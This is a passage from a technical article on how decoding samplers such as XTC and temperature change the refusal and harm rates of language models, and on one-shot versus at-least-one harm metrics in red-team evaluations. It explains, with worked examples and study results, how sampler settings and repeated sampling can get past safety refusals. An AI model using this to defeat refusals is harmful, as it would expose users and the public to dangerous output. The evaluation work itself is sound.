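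Running a truncation sampler first can prevent this. Min-p at 0.05 discards every token below 4.5%, so only "I" and "Sorry" are left, and XTC can only replace one refusal opening with the other. Top-p at 0.95 does the same, because "I" and "Sorry" add up to 96%. The min-p of 0.02 that p-e-w recommends with XTC is too loose to help. It lowers the cut-off to 1.8%, so "Sure" remains and ends up at 33%, slightly higher than with no truncation.

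*T* = 2 raises "Sure" to about 12%, so whether temperature or XTC exposes more compliance here depends on τ. The temperature column treats "Other" as a single token. If the same 1% were spread evenly over 100 tokens, those tokens would have a combined probability of 42% at *T* = 2, and "Sure" would get only 7%. The XTC columns would not change, because XTC preserves the odds among surviving tokens. A high temperature without truncation can therefore lower the refusal rate largely by producing openings that lead to neither a refusal nor a compliant answer.

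XTC does nothing when one opening word is nearly certain. But a model can be almost certain to refuse even when the probability is split between several opening words. If "I" has a probability of 50%, "Sorry" 47%, "Sure" 2% and all other words 1%, XTC at τ = 0.1 removes "I", which raises "Sorry" to 94% and "Sure" only to 4%. This changes the wording much more than the chance of compliance.

### Several plausible openings

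Compliance can increase much more when the complying opening is eligible. In the next example, the two refusal openings have a combined probability of 85%, and τ is 0.1.

| Opening | T = 1 | XTC | T = 0.5 | T = 0.5, then XTC | XTC, then T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 55% | 0 | 74.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Sorry | 30% | 0 | 22.1% | 85.5% | 0 |
| Sure | 12% | 80% | 3.5% | 13.7% | 94.1% |
| Other | 3% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% |

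All three named openings reach the threshold, so XTC removes both refusals and "Sure" rises from 12% to 80%.

This result depends on "Sure" being the least likely of the three. If "Sure" and "Sorry" swapped probabilities, XTC at ρ = 1 would give "Sorry" a probability of 80% and cut "Sure" from 30% under ordinary sampling to zero. A red team that tested only with this setting would never see a response that begins with "Sure". In general, XTC raises the total probability of complying openings only when they make up a smaller share of the removed probability than of the whole distribution. XTC can make a model that usually complies look safer, so the harm rate measured with it isn't an upper bound on the rate under other samplers.

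Truncation doesn't always protect the refusal either. In the 90% example, top-p at 0.95 protected it by discarding "Sure". Here the same setting discards only "Other", so once XTC removes the refusals, "Sure" is the only token left and has a probability of 100%.

Whether temperature runs before or after XTC matters just as much. On its own, *T* = 0.5 lowers "Sure" to 3.5%, which is why testers tend to regard a low temperature as cautious. If temperature runs before XTC, it pushes "Sure" below the threshold, so XTC keeps "Sorry" and "Sure" ends up at about 14%. If temperature runs after XTC, "Sure" is already the most likely token, and the low temperature raises its probability from 80% to 94%.

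A high temperature can have the reverse effect. In the 90% example, XTC at τ = 0.1 did nothing. Applying *T* = 2 first raises both "Sorry" and "Sure" above 10%, so XTC removes "I" and "Sorry", and "Sure" reaches 63%. If XTC runs first, "Sure" stays at the 12% that temperature alone gives it.

Published descriptions differ on whether XTC runs before or after temperature. Weidmann and colleagues say it can run after, so that eligibility depends on the temperature-adjusted probabilities. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, part of the local model runner llama.cpp, lists the default order as truncation, XTC, then temperature. XTC is off by default, but top-p (0.95), min-p (0.05) and temperature (0.8) are on, so someone who enables XTC and changes nothing else is testing a combination of samplers.

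### How far XTC can raise a token

There is a limit to how much XTC can change at one position. When it intervenes, the token it keeps has a probability of at least τ. Write *Z* for the combined probability of all surviving tokens before renormalisation. The kept token is one of them, so *Z* ≥ τ, and for every survivor

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z* ≤ *p*(*v*) / τ

At τ = 0.1, XTC can make a token at most ten times as likely in one step. The first example used τ = 0.05, which allows up to a twentyfold increase, and the actual increase was tenfold. In the second example, it was about 6.7-fold. A token below the threshold stays less likely than the token XTC keeps, so it can't reach 50% by itself, but several such tokens together can.

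The limit applies to the distribution XTC receives, which may differ from the model's own. In the 90% example, applying *T* = 2 before XTC raised the probability of "Sure" from 3% to 63%, a 21-fold increase, even though the threshold limits XTC to a tenfold increase. Temperature raised the probability about fourfold, and XTC then raised it about fivefold.

When ρ is below 1, the average distribution at a position where XTC can act is a mixture:

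*m*(*v*) = (1 − ρ) *p*(*v*) + ρ *q*(*v*)

A removed token keeps a fraction 1 − ρ of its original probability, and a surviving token's probability grows by a factor of at most 1 + ρ(1/τ − 1), which is 5.5 when ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. With these settings, "Sure" in the second example has a probability of 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 80% = 46%. If "Sure" and "Sorry" are swapped, "Sure" keeps a probability of 15% instead of dropping to zero. A red team that uses XTC to search for failures has good reason to set ρ below 1, because every opening that was possible before XTC then remains possible.

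### New failures or more frequent ones

A failure is reachable under a sampler if its probability is above zero. Greedy decoding can reach only one response per prompt, so XTC can easily produce failures that would never appear in a greedy test. Under unrestricted sampling at *T* = 1, the softmax gives every token some probability, so every response is already reachable and XTC can't add any. XTC still makes some failures more frequent and, at ρ = 1, makes others impossible.

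When the baseline truncates, the answer again depends on whether XTC runs before or after truncation. XTC can't restore a token that truncation has already discarded, but it can keep one from being discarded if it runs first. In the 90% example, min-p at 0.05 removes "Sure". If XTC runs first at τ = 0.05, the top probability falls to 60% and the min-p cut-off to 3%, so "Sure", now at 30%, survives.

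The limit also gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary samples it would take to find the same failure. If a complying opening has probability *q* when XTC intervenes, it had at least τ*q* beforehand. An opening that appears in half of all responses under XTC at τ = 0.1 must therefore have had at least 5% at *T* = 1, and would have taken 20 or fewer ordinary samples to find on average. In the second example, ten ordinary samples would include "Sure" at least once 72% of the time. In the 90% example, they would include it 26% of the time, compared with 97% for ten samples under XTC at τ = 0.05. So when a failure depends on one token, XTC mostly reduces the number of samples needed, and a tester could find the same failure without it by drawing more.

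Some evidence suggests that ordinary sampling does find such failures. Howard and colleagues also ran their test at *T* = 1, sampling ten responses to each prompt that the model had refused under greedy decoding. The share of prompts with at least one coherent response that didn't refuse ranged from 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 17.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Every model ran with truncation, so unrestricted sampling might have found more. Qwen2.5-7B used top-p at 0.8, which would have removed "Sure" in both of the examples above.

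The argument is weaker when a harmful response depends on several choices. Suppose the model has to take a complying option at three separate positions, each with the probabilities of the second example. At *T* = 1 the probability of this is 0.12³, or about 1 in 580. Under XTC it is 0.8³, or 51%. This is an increase by a factor of nearly 300, and the limit for three interventions at τ = 0.1 is 1,000. In such a case, XTC could expose a failure that a tester sampling an ordinary number of responses would probably miss. Whether real refusals contain several such positions in a row is an empirical question that can't be settled with activation rates from creative writing.

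### Measured probabilities at the start of a refusal

To apply this to a real model, a tester needs the probability of each opening on each harmful prompt. Published work mostly reports averages or sums. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates the probability of refusal by adding the first-token probabilities of a few refusal openings, such as "I" and "As" for Qwen's chat models. It also plots the ten most likely first tokens for Gemma 2B IT, averaged over 128 harmful instructions.

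A tester can't work out from an average how often XTC would act. A mean of 90% for "I" could come from a model that gives it 90% on every prompt, or from one that gives it nearly 100% on most prompts and splits the probability among several tokens on the rest. In the second case, XTC would mainly affect the prompts with split probability. The researchers also dropped harmful instructions from their validation and test sets when the summed refusal probability was below 50%. This is reasonable for studying how refusal works inside a model, but the dropped prompts are among those where XTC is likely to matter most.

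XTC also depends on how the probability divides among individual tokens, which the sum leaves out. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, measures first tokens on harmful and harmless requests. Refusals typically began with "I". On harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 26%, so answers opened in many different ways. If complying openings are as scattered on harmful requests, few of them will reach τ. Suppose the 12% for "Sure" in the second example were divided equally among three complying openings. None would be eligible at τ = 0.1, so XTC would keep "Sorry", which would rise to 67%. The three openings together would rise to 27%, compared with 80% for "Sure" alone.

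Refusal openings aren't always nearly certain. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) detects toxic prompts using the probability that the response opens with a word like "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I". It notes that this probability can be quite low and still differ greatly between toxic and benign prompts. A red team that assumed every refused prompt looked like the 90% example could therefore underestimate how often XTC would intervene.

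The probability of the most common refusal opening is also an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct begins with "I can't" with labels for its full responses to 11,000 prompts. The phrase accounts for about 88% of refusals, but its probability predicts refusal with an AUROC of only 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. This is probably due in part to the study's broad definition of refusal, which includes responses that redirect the user or decline only part of the request, and these can begin in other ways.

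The same study has to combine two versions of "I can't" because the curly and straight apostrophes produce different tokens. XTC would treat these tokens as competing choices. If both reached τ and no other token did, XTC would remove the more likely one and keep the other, leaving the refusal just as firm. Counting how often XTC intervened will therefore overestimate how often it changed what the model was going to say.

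In Howard and colleagues' tests, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". Greedy output can't show whether the probability of those words was 51% or 99%. But when the researchers sampled the same prompts at *T* = 2, 57% of the responses still repeated the first four tokens, which works out at about 87% per token. This suggests that the model's probability is strongly concentrated on that opening, though truncation accounts for part of the effect.

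### After the opening

The opening of a response often doesn't settle whether the model refuses, although the examples treat it as if it did. "I" can continue as "I'm sorry" or "I'm happy to help", and even "I can" can become "I can't". XTC may be inactive at the first token and still take effect at the second or third, where the choice between refusing and answering is more open. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin each refusal with a special token. Even in these models, the token makes a refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee one.

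A response can also begin by complying and end in a refusal. Howard and colleagues found 31 greedy refusals, out of 8,512 across seven models, that began by offering help or starting the task and later declined. The refusal came a median of 22 tokens into the response, and in 29 of the 31 cases it came before any of the requested content. Such responses are rare under greedy decoding, but they could be more common when a sampler selects a complying opening for a model that would otherwise have refused. A tester who counted every "Sure" as a failure would then overstate the harm rate. When the researchers sampled the same 31 prompts at *T* = 2, about a third of the responses were coherent and didn't refuse, and a tenth were harmful.

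Replacing one refusal opening with another may not be harmless. Howard and colleagues also tracked an internal feature of Qwen2.5-7B that tends to be active during refusals. It was active at 56% of the first four positions when a *T* = 2 sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the sample began with a different refusal. This is a correlation, and a less active feature doesn't mean the model went on to comply, but it is a reason to check whether the refusals XTC substitutes hold up as well as the originals.

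Other evidence suggests that changing a single token won't always undo a refusal. A simple classifier using a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, predicted greedy refusals with an AUROC of at least 0.992 on all seven models. The sampler doesn't alter that state, so a model could still return to refusing after "Sure". However, Qi and colleagues found that harmful completions became common once a response contained several tokens of a harmful answer. Whether a model returns to refusing probably depends on how far into the response its safety training extends.

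Models that reason before answering complicate this further. Howard and colleagues tested seven models without reasoning, turning it off wherever a model supported it. If a model concludes in its reasoning that it should decline, the opening of the refusal may be close to certain by the time the visible answer begins, and XTC would not change it. But the reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens, and XTC could alter the conclusion at any of them. When Weidmann and colleagues first ran DeepSeek R1 with a limit of 176 tokens, it produced only reasoning. For their main comparison across models, they raised the limit and removed the reasoning before measuring diversity. But they describe another set of DeepSeek results, also on creative prompts, as based on the reasoning, and there XTC made the wording more varied and less repetitive. Those measures don't show whether XTC changes the conclusion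 the model reaches. For reasoning models, the most important probabilities may be those at the point in the reasoning where the model judges the request, and a tester who measures only the first word of the answer would miss them.

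## Deciding what the harm rate counts

A tester who knows how likely a model is to respond harmfully to each prompt still has to combine those probabilities into one rate. Two common ways of doing this can give 20% and nearly 100% for the same model and sampler. Much of the disagreement about whether decoding settings undermine safety training comes from comparing one kind of rate with the other.

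### One response or any of several

Here, *p_x* is the probability that a single sampled response to prompt *x* is harmful. The one-shot harm rate, *H*₁, is the average of these probabilities over the test set *D*, as in the earlier formula for *H*.

A tester can sample fifty responses to each prompt and still report a one-shot rate, as long as the average includes every response. The extra samples make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates.

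The at-least-one harm rate counts a prompt as a failure if any of its *K* responses is harmful. If the responses are independent, all *K* avoid harm with probability (1 − *p_x*)^*K*, so at least one is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − *p_x*)^*K*. The rate is again the average over prompts:

*H_K* = (1/|*D*|) Σ_{x in D} [1 − (1 − *p_x*)^*K*]

If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time it is sent, the chance of at least one harmful response is 9.6% in ten responses and 63% in a hundred. This calculation applies when a tester sends the same prompt repeatedly with fresh random seeds, but not when a user rewrites the prompt after each refusal, because each version then has its own probability.

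The three invented test sets below each contain 100 prompts and have a one-shot rate of 20%.

| Test set | One-shot | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts always fail, 80 never do | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 prompts fail half the time, 60 never do | 20% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All 100 prompts fail with probability 0.2 | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

If 20 prompts always fail and the others never do, more samples find nothing new. If every prompt fails one time in five, 49 samples will almost certainly include a failure for all of them. In general, the one-shot rate only limits the at-least-one rate to a range:

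*H*₁ ≤ *H_K* ≤ 1 − (1 − *H*₁)^*K*

The at-least-one rate is at its lower limit when each prompt either always or never fails, and at its upper limit when all prompts have the same probability of failing. At *K* = 49, a one-shot rate of 20% is compatible with almost any at-least-one rate above 20%.

Published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, fall between these limits. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every case, those rates would be 38% and 99%. The model was therefore probably much more vulnerable in some cases than in others, although the attempts may not have been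 independent samples of the same attack.

### The worst of 392 responses

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues published what became the standard evidence that changing the sampler could defeat safety training. They observed that developers usually tested open models at one default setting. Llama 2's developers, for example, had reported violation rates below 5% for their chat models. Huang and colleagues varied temperature, top-k and top-p on 11 open models, and ran them with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They tested the models on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 instructions covering ten kinds of malicious intent. They reported harm rates above 95%, up from 0% for models with safety training. Only Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat had documented safety training, so the later dispute concerns those two.

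Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the high figure depends heavily on how Huang and colleagues counted failures. Huang and colleagues used 49 sampler settings, with temperatures up to 1.0. A few were duplicates, since top-p with *p* = 1 at *T* = 1 is ordinary sampling at *T* = 1. For the two Llama chat models, they drew eight responses at each setting, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model then picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier decided whether it counted as a failure.

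This is an at-least-one rate with *K* = 392, spread across many samplers. If *p_{x,s}* is the one-shot probability for prompt *x* at setting *s*, the chance that the prompt fails is

1 − Π_s (1 − *p_{x,s}*)⁸

A prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time at every setting has a 98% chance of producing at least one across all samples. A 0.76% chance per sample, for every prompt and setting, would be enough for an overall rate of 95%. We therefore can't tell from a 95% rate whether any one setting makes a harmful response likely.

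Selecting responses with the scoring model closely approximated taking the worst response directly. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge itself to pick the response, the harm rate was only modestly higher. This comparison does not test whether a judge's labels are correct. Human raters found harmful instructions in just over half of the outputs that Huang and colleagues had flagged.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with GCG, an attack that searches for a string to append to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for varying the sampler and 31% for GCG. But GCG got only one response per prompt, using the final string from a 500-step search. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They suggest a fairer test would also count GCG as successful if any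 of 392 strings from its search worked.

That would equalise the number of responses but not the computing time. Huang and colleagues reported that their method needed about a thirtieth of the computing time GCG did. An attacker with limited computing time might reasonably prefer many quick samples to one string that takes much longer to produce, so a comparison can reasonably give the two methods different numbers of responses. It is misleading if it is used to support a claim about how effective each attempt is.

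The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, one that sets the request inside a story and one that repeatedly rewrites it. When the story attack was allowed one response and rewriting up to 25, rewriting led 64% to 32%. When each was allowed up to five, the story attack led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

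A study that tries many samplers can also report the single setting with the highest harm rate over the whole test set, or use the worst setting for each prompt, as Huang and colleagues did. If a test set has two prompts, and one gets a harmful response only at *T* = 0.7 and the other only at *T* = 1, each setting has a harm rate of 50%, but the per-prompt method gives 100%. Papers don't name these quantities consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues call the at-least-one rate "Top-1", a term that others use for the best single attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the clearer names ASR@1 and ASR@N, where ASR stands for attack success rate and N is the number of attempts.

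### What happened when the two rates were separated

To find out how much of the increase came from the sampler, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on both Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 prompts. They drew 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings, and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. With this many responses per setting, they could calculate both rates for each sampler separately.

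On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 at every setting except the highest temperatures. The at-least-one rate over 49 responses rose with higher temperatures or looser top-k and top-p settings. At most settings, a single response was therefore no more likely to be harmful, but a user who sampled repeatedly was more likely to get at least one harmful response.

Histograms of the one-shot probabilities for individual prompts show how both can be true. As the temperature rose, many prompts that had often produced harmful responses did so less often, while the probability for other prompts rose slightly from effectively zero. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but the small increases had a large effect over 49 samples. The following invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect.

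| Sampler | 20 vulnerable prompts | Other 80 prompts | One-shot | At least one in 10 | At least one in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 95% each | 0% each | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature | 75% each | 5% each | 19% | 52% | 94% |

At a low temperature, the model gives almost the same response every time, so repeating a request achieves little. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes answers a prompt it usually refuses, or refuses one it usually answers.

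The histograms can't show that the probability of a harmful response is exactly zero. If none of 49 responses is harmful, the true probability could still be as high as about 6%. Some prompts that seemed completely safe at a low temperature may have had a small chance of producing a harmful response, and the rise in the at-least-one rate doesn't depend on whether they did.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding setting doesn't "per se" raise the harm rate. They attribute the increase to combining a high-entropy sampler with counting any failure among many samples. For the 13B model, the evidence supports this and contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that particular settings make a model more vulnerable. But the sampler still matters, because a persistent user gets almost nothing from repeating a request under greedy decoding and much more at *T* = 1.

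The conclusion also fits the smaller model, Llama 2 7B Chat, less well. Its one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so a typical response did become more dangerous. Two models, both from 2023, are too few to show which pattern is more common, but tests of later models give further evidence.

It also leaves the reported baseline of 0% unexplained. If the one-shot rate on the 13B model was already near 20% at conservative settings, a sampler change can't account for the whole rise from zero. The system prompt, which Huang and colleagues varied along with the sampler, is one likely cause. Removing its safety instructions could raise the harm rate with no change in decoding. Their 95% would then combine the effects of the system prompt, the sampler and the number of responses.

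Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without any attack, using 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 responses per prompt at *T* = 2, Llama 2 Chat failed at least once on 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues, who also counted success in any of about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the strongest method on the 7B model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the similarity between 83% and 88% is only suggestive. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe the model they tested as 7B in their main text but as 13B in their appendix.

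Many of those 160 prompts aren't clearly harmful. Some ask for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate policy for only one of the ten political prompts. Chu and colleagues had recorded a one-shot rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack. The 83% is therefore weak evidence about how often the model gives dangerous help. It better supports requiring new attacks to beat repeated sampling, since a method that gets 50 attempts may owe much of its success to repetition.

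### How head exclusion could affect the two rates

High temperatures raised the at-least-one rate on the 13B model while leaving the average nearly unchanged, but XTC could do the opposite. Prompt A is the earlier example with three eligible openings, where "Sure" has a probability of 12%. Prompt B is the same except that "Sorry" and "Sure" swap probabilities. We assume that a response is harmful exactly when it begins with "Sure", and we set τ at 0.1.

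| Sampler | Prompt A | Prompt B | One-shot | At least one in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 12% | 30% | 21% | 85% |
| XTC, ρ = 1 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| XTC, ρ = 0.5 | 46% | 15% | 30.5% | 90% |

At ρ = 1, XTC almost doubles the one-shot rate but lowers the at-least-one rate from 85% to 50%, because prompt B can no longer fail. A tester who reported only one of these rates could conclude that XTC made the model more dangerous or safer, depending on which one. At ρ = 0.5, both rates rise. In real test sets, XTC would do nothing at the first token on many prompts, so the changes would probably be smaller. But the example shows that a test of head exclusion needs to report both rates and compare them with ordinary sampling using the same number of responses.

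### Choosing a rate for the question

For someone who sends a request once and reads the reply, the relevant figure is the one-shot rate under the sampler the product uses. An at-least-one rate would exaggerate this person's exposure, because it counts harm in any of several replies and they see only one.

A persistent user can keep asking until the model complies, so the at-least-one rate is more relevant, with *K* set to the number of attempts the user could realistically make. Nguyen and colleagues measured this rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 50 AdvBench requests and no attack. They sampled with top-k and top-p active and *T* = 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a failure. With 100 responses per request, a judge model found at least one failure for half of the requests, compared with 80% and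 100% for the other two judges and about 42% in an informal check by hand.

The results of 0% and 50% are compatible. If 25 requests each had at least one harmful response, then at least 25 of the 5,000 responses were harmful, which is 0.5%. At that rate, a test with one response to each of 50 requests would find no failures about 78% of the time. The one-shot rate could be higher than 0.5%, because some requests may have failed many times. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figure doesn't estimate the one-shot rate. They recommend plotting the share of failed requests against the number of attempts, which would show whether a model resists persistent users or just refuses most of the time.

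The same problem arises with any at-least-one rate reported alone. The International AI Safety Report (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. It states *K*, which many reports don't, but if the ten attempts were independent, the average success rate per attempt could be anything from 7% to 50%. Reporting the single-attempt rate as well avoids this. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives both rates. Prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

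Even a well-measured at-least-one rate can overstate or understate the risk from a persistent user. It can overstate the risk because someone who wants instructions they don't already understand may struggle to recognise the harmful response among the refusals and nonsense. It can understate the risk because users can reword a request as well as repeat it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%, an increase that no realistic number of repetitions of the original wording would have revealed.

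Very rare failures also matter when a deployment produces millions of responses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models without using any attack, and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses at *T* = 1.

| Model | Harmful under greedy decoding | At least one harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
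| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increases don't isolate the effect of *T* = 1, because the comparison changes both the sampler and the number of responses. With 10,000 chances per request, even a very small rate of judge error could also produce many false failures. But the table is good evidence that greedy refusals are a poor guide to rare responses. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues drew few samples, but on more after 1,000 samples per request. A claim that one model is safer than another may therefore hold only for a particular *K*.

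None of these percentages is a forecast of harm in deployment, because a deployed model also receives ordinary requests. The expected number of harmful responses is the number of harmful requests multiplied by the one-shot rate on requests like them, not by the at-least-one rate on a test set. For example, if a service receives ten million requests a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the one-shot rate is 0.5%, the service would produce about 50 harmful responses a day.

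A developer who wants to know whether a catastrophic response will ever occur needs a different calculation. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The expected number is one a day, and the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this probability the aggregate risk. For *n* requests with one response each, it is

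1 − Π_{i=1}^{n} (1 − *p_i*)

Here the product runs over different requests, whereas the at-least-one rate repeats each request *K* times and then averages over the test set.

Jones and colleagues also define the worst-query risk, the highest one-shot probability among the *n* requests, and the behaviour frequency, the share of requests whose probability exceeds a chosen cut-off. These measures can distinguish models that have the same average. Suppose that one model has a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to any request, while another always responds harmfully to one request in a million and never to the rest. Both have the same one-shot rate, but over a large number of requests the worst-query risk is one in a million for the first and close to 100% for the second. Anyone who finds the request that always fails can repeat it successfully, and a developer who finds it can try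 to fix it, but a model with evenly spread failures has no such request to find.

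## Measuring how refusals change with temperature and seed

A tester can measure how much a harm rate depends on temperature and chance by running a sweep, which means sending the same prompts at several temperatures, with several random seeds at each. Everything else stays fixed, including the system prompt, the truncation sampler and the length limit. Published sweeps appear to disagree. Some find that refusals weaken as the temperature rises, but one finds the least compliance at its highest temperature, and another finds slightly more harm under greedy decoding than in single sampled responses. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies count.

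### Setting up a sweep

The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, labelled in advance, because a missing refusal is a problem only if the model should have refused. The tester runs each prompt with greedy decoding as a baseline, then samples several responses to it at each temperature. The judge needs a separate label for incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor useful help.

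If the tester keeps the results for each prompt, the one-shot harm rate on the harmful prompts can be split according to what the model did under greedy decoding:

*H*₁(*T*) = *r* · *b*(*T*) + (1 − *r*) · *c*(*T*)

Here *r* is the share of prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, *b*(*T*) is the average probability of a harmful response to those prompts at temperature *T*, and *c*(*T*) is the same average for the other prompts. Under greedy decoding *b* is zero, so sampling can only raise it. But sampling can lower *c*, because the model may sometimes refuse a request that it answers under greedy decoding.

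Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding and responds harmfully to the other 10. At *T* = 1, 4% of its responses to the 90 prompts and 60% of its responses to the 10 are harmful. The overall harm rate is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%, slightly below the greedy rate of 10%. A researcher who followed only the 90 refused prompts would conclude that sampling had weakened the model's safety, while one who looked only at the overall rate would find almost no change.

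Using more seeds makes the results more precise. In tests by Howard and colleagues, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals that survived sampling at *T* = 2 on the JailbreakBench prompts had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points between seeds. A tester who used one seed could easily mistake variation of that size for an effect of temperature. Averaging ten seeds reduces the standard error to about 1.9 points.

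### Greedy refusals at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues ran the broadest of these sweeps, on seven models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. Each model refused between 1,107 and 1,313 of the 2,650 prompts under greedy decoding. The researchers then sampled ten responses to each refused prompt at each temperature. In the table, "refusals kept" is the share of those responses that were still coherent refusals, averaged over the three prompt sets. "Any of ten" is the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten responses was coherent and didn't refuse.

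| Model | Refusals kept, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Any of ten, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 92.8% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 95.2% | 92.0% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
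| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Every model kept fewer refusals as the temperature rose. The average share kept fell from 96.8% at *T* = 1 to 95.1% at *T* = 1.5 and 91.9% at *T* = 2. Model size was a poor predictor of these losses. Gemma-4-E4B lost more refusals than the smaller E2B, and the largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost the most at *T* = 2.

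The models also ran with different truncation samplers, so the table doesn't compare them under equal conditions. Six used their developers' default or recommended settings, which ranged from top-p at 0.8 with top-k at 20 for Qwen2.5 to top-p at 0.95 with top-k at 64 for the Gemma models. In a pilot run with Llama's default of top-p at 0.9, an automatic detector flagged 70.5% of its responses as incoherent at *T* = 1.5 and 99.97% at *T* = 2. Howard and colleagues therefore gave Llama a stricter method called p-less sampling, which adapts its cut-off to the next-token distribution. Llama's 92.2% at *T* = 2 applies to the model with p-less sampling, not with its default settings.

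The table also counts a refusal as lost when an incoherent response replaces it. This mattered most for Qwen3.8-27B, for which up to 7.2% of responses to one group of prompts were incoherent at *T* = 2. For the other models, coherent responses probably replaced most of the lost refusals.

The remaining refusals also changed in form. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding, the share of responses that began with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at *T* = 1 to 47.3% at *T* = 2. The share that the judges labelled as refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, so detecting refusals by their opening words would have greatly overstated the decline.

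### Lost refusals and harmful responses

Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the refused prompts were harmless. When sampling turns one of these refusals into an answer, the model becomes more helpful without becoming less safe.

Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,107 prompts under greedy decoding, 1,019 harmful and 88 harmless. The published figures imply that at *T* = 2 it lost about 7.5% of its refusals of harmful prompts and roughly 28% of its refusals of harmless ones. Harmless prompts therefore accounted for about a quarter of the lost refusals, though they were only 8% of the refused set. One would expect this if the model was less certain about refusing them.

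Sampling also adds refusals, which a study of only the prompts refused under greedy decoding can't detect. Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. In an average run at *T* = 2, it refused about 943 of those 1,019 prompts and about 41 others. The lost refusals lowered its refusal rate by about 6 points, and the new ones raised it by about 3. Across all seven models and three prompt sets, the share of harmful prompts that received a coherent refusal fell by an average of 3 points between greedy decoding and *T* = 2. The largest fall was 9.6 points, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, while Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more often on two of the three sets.

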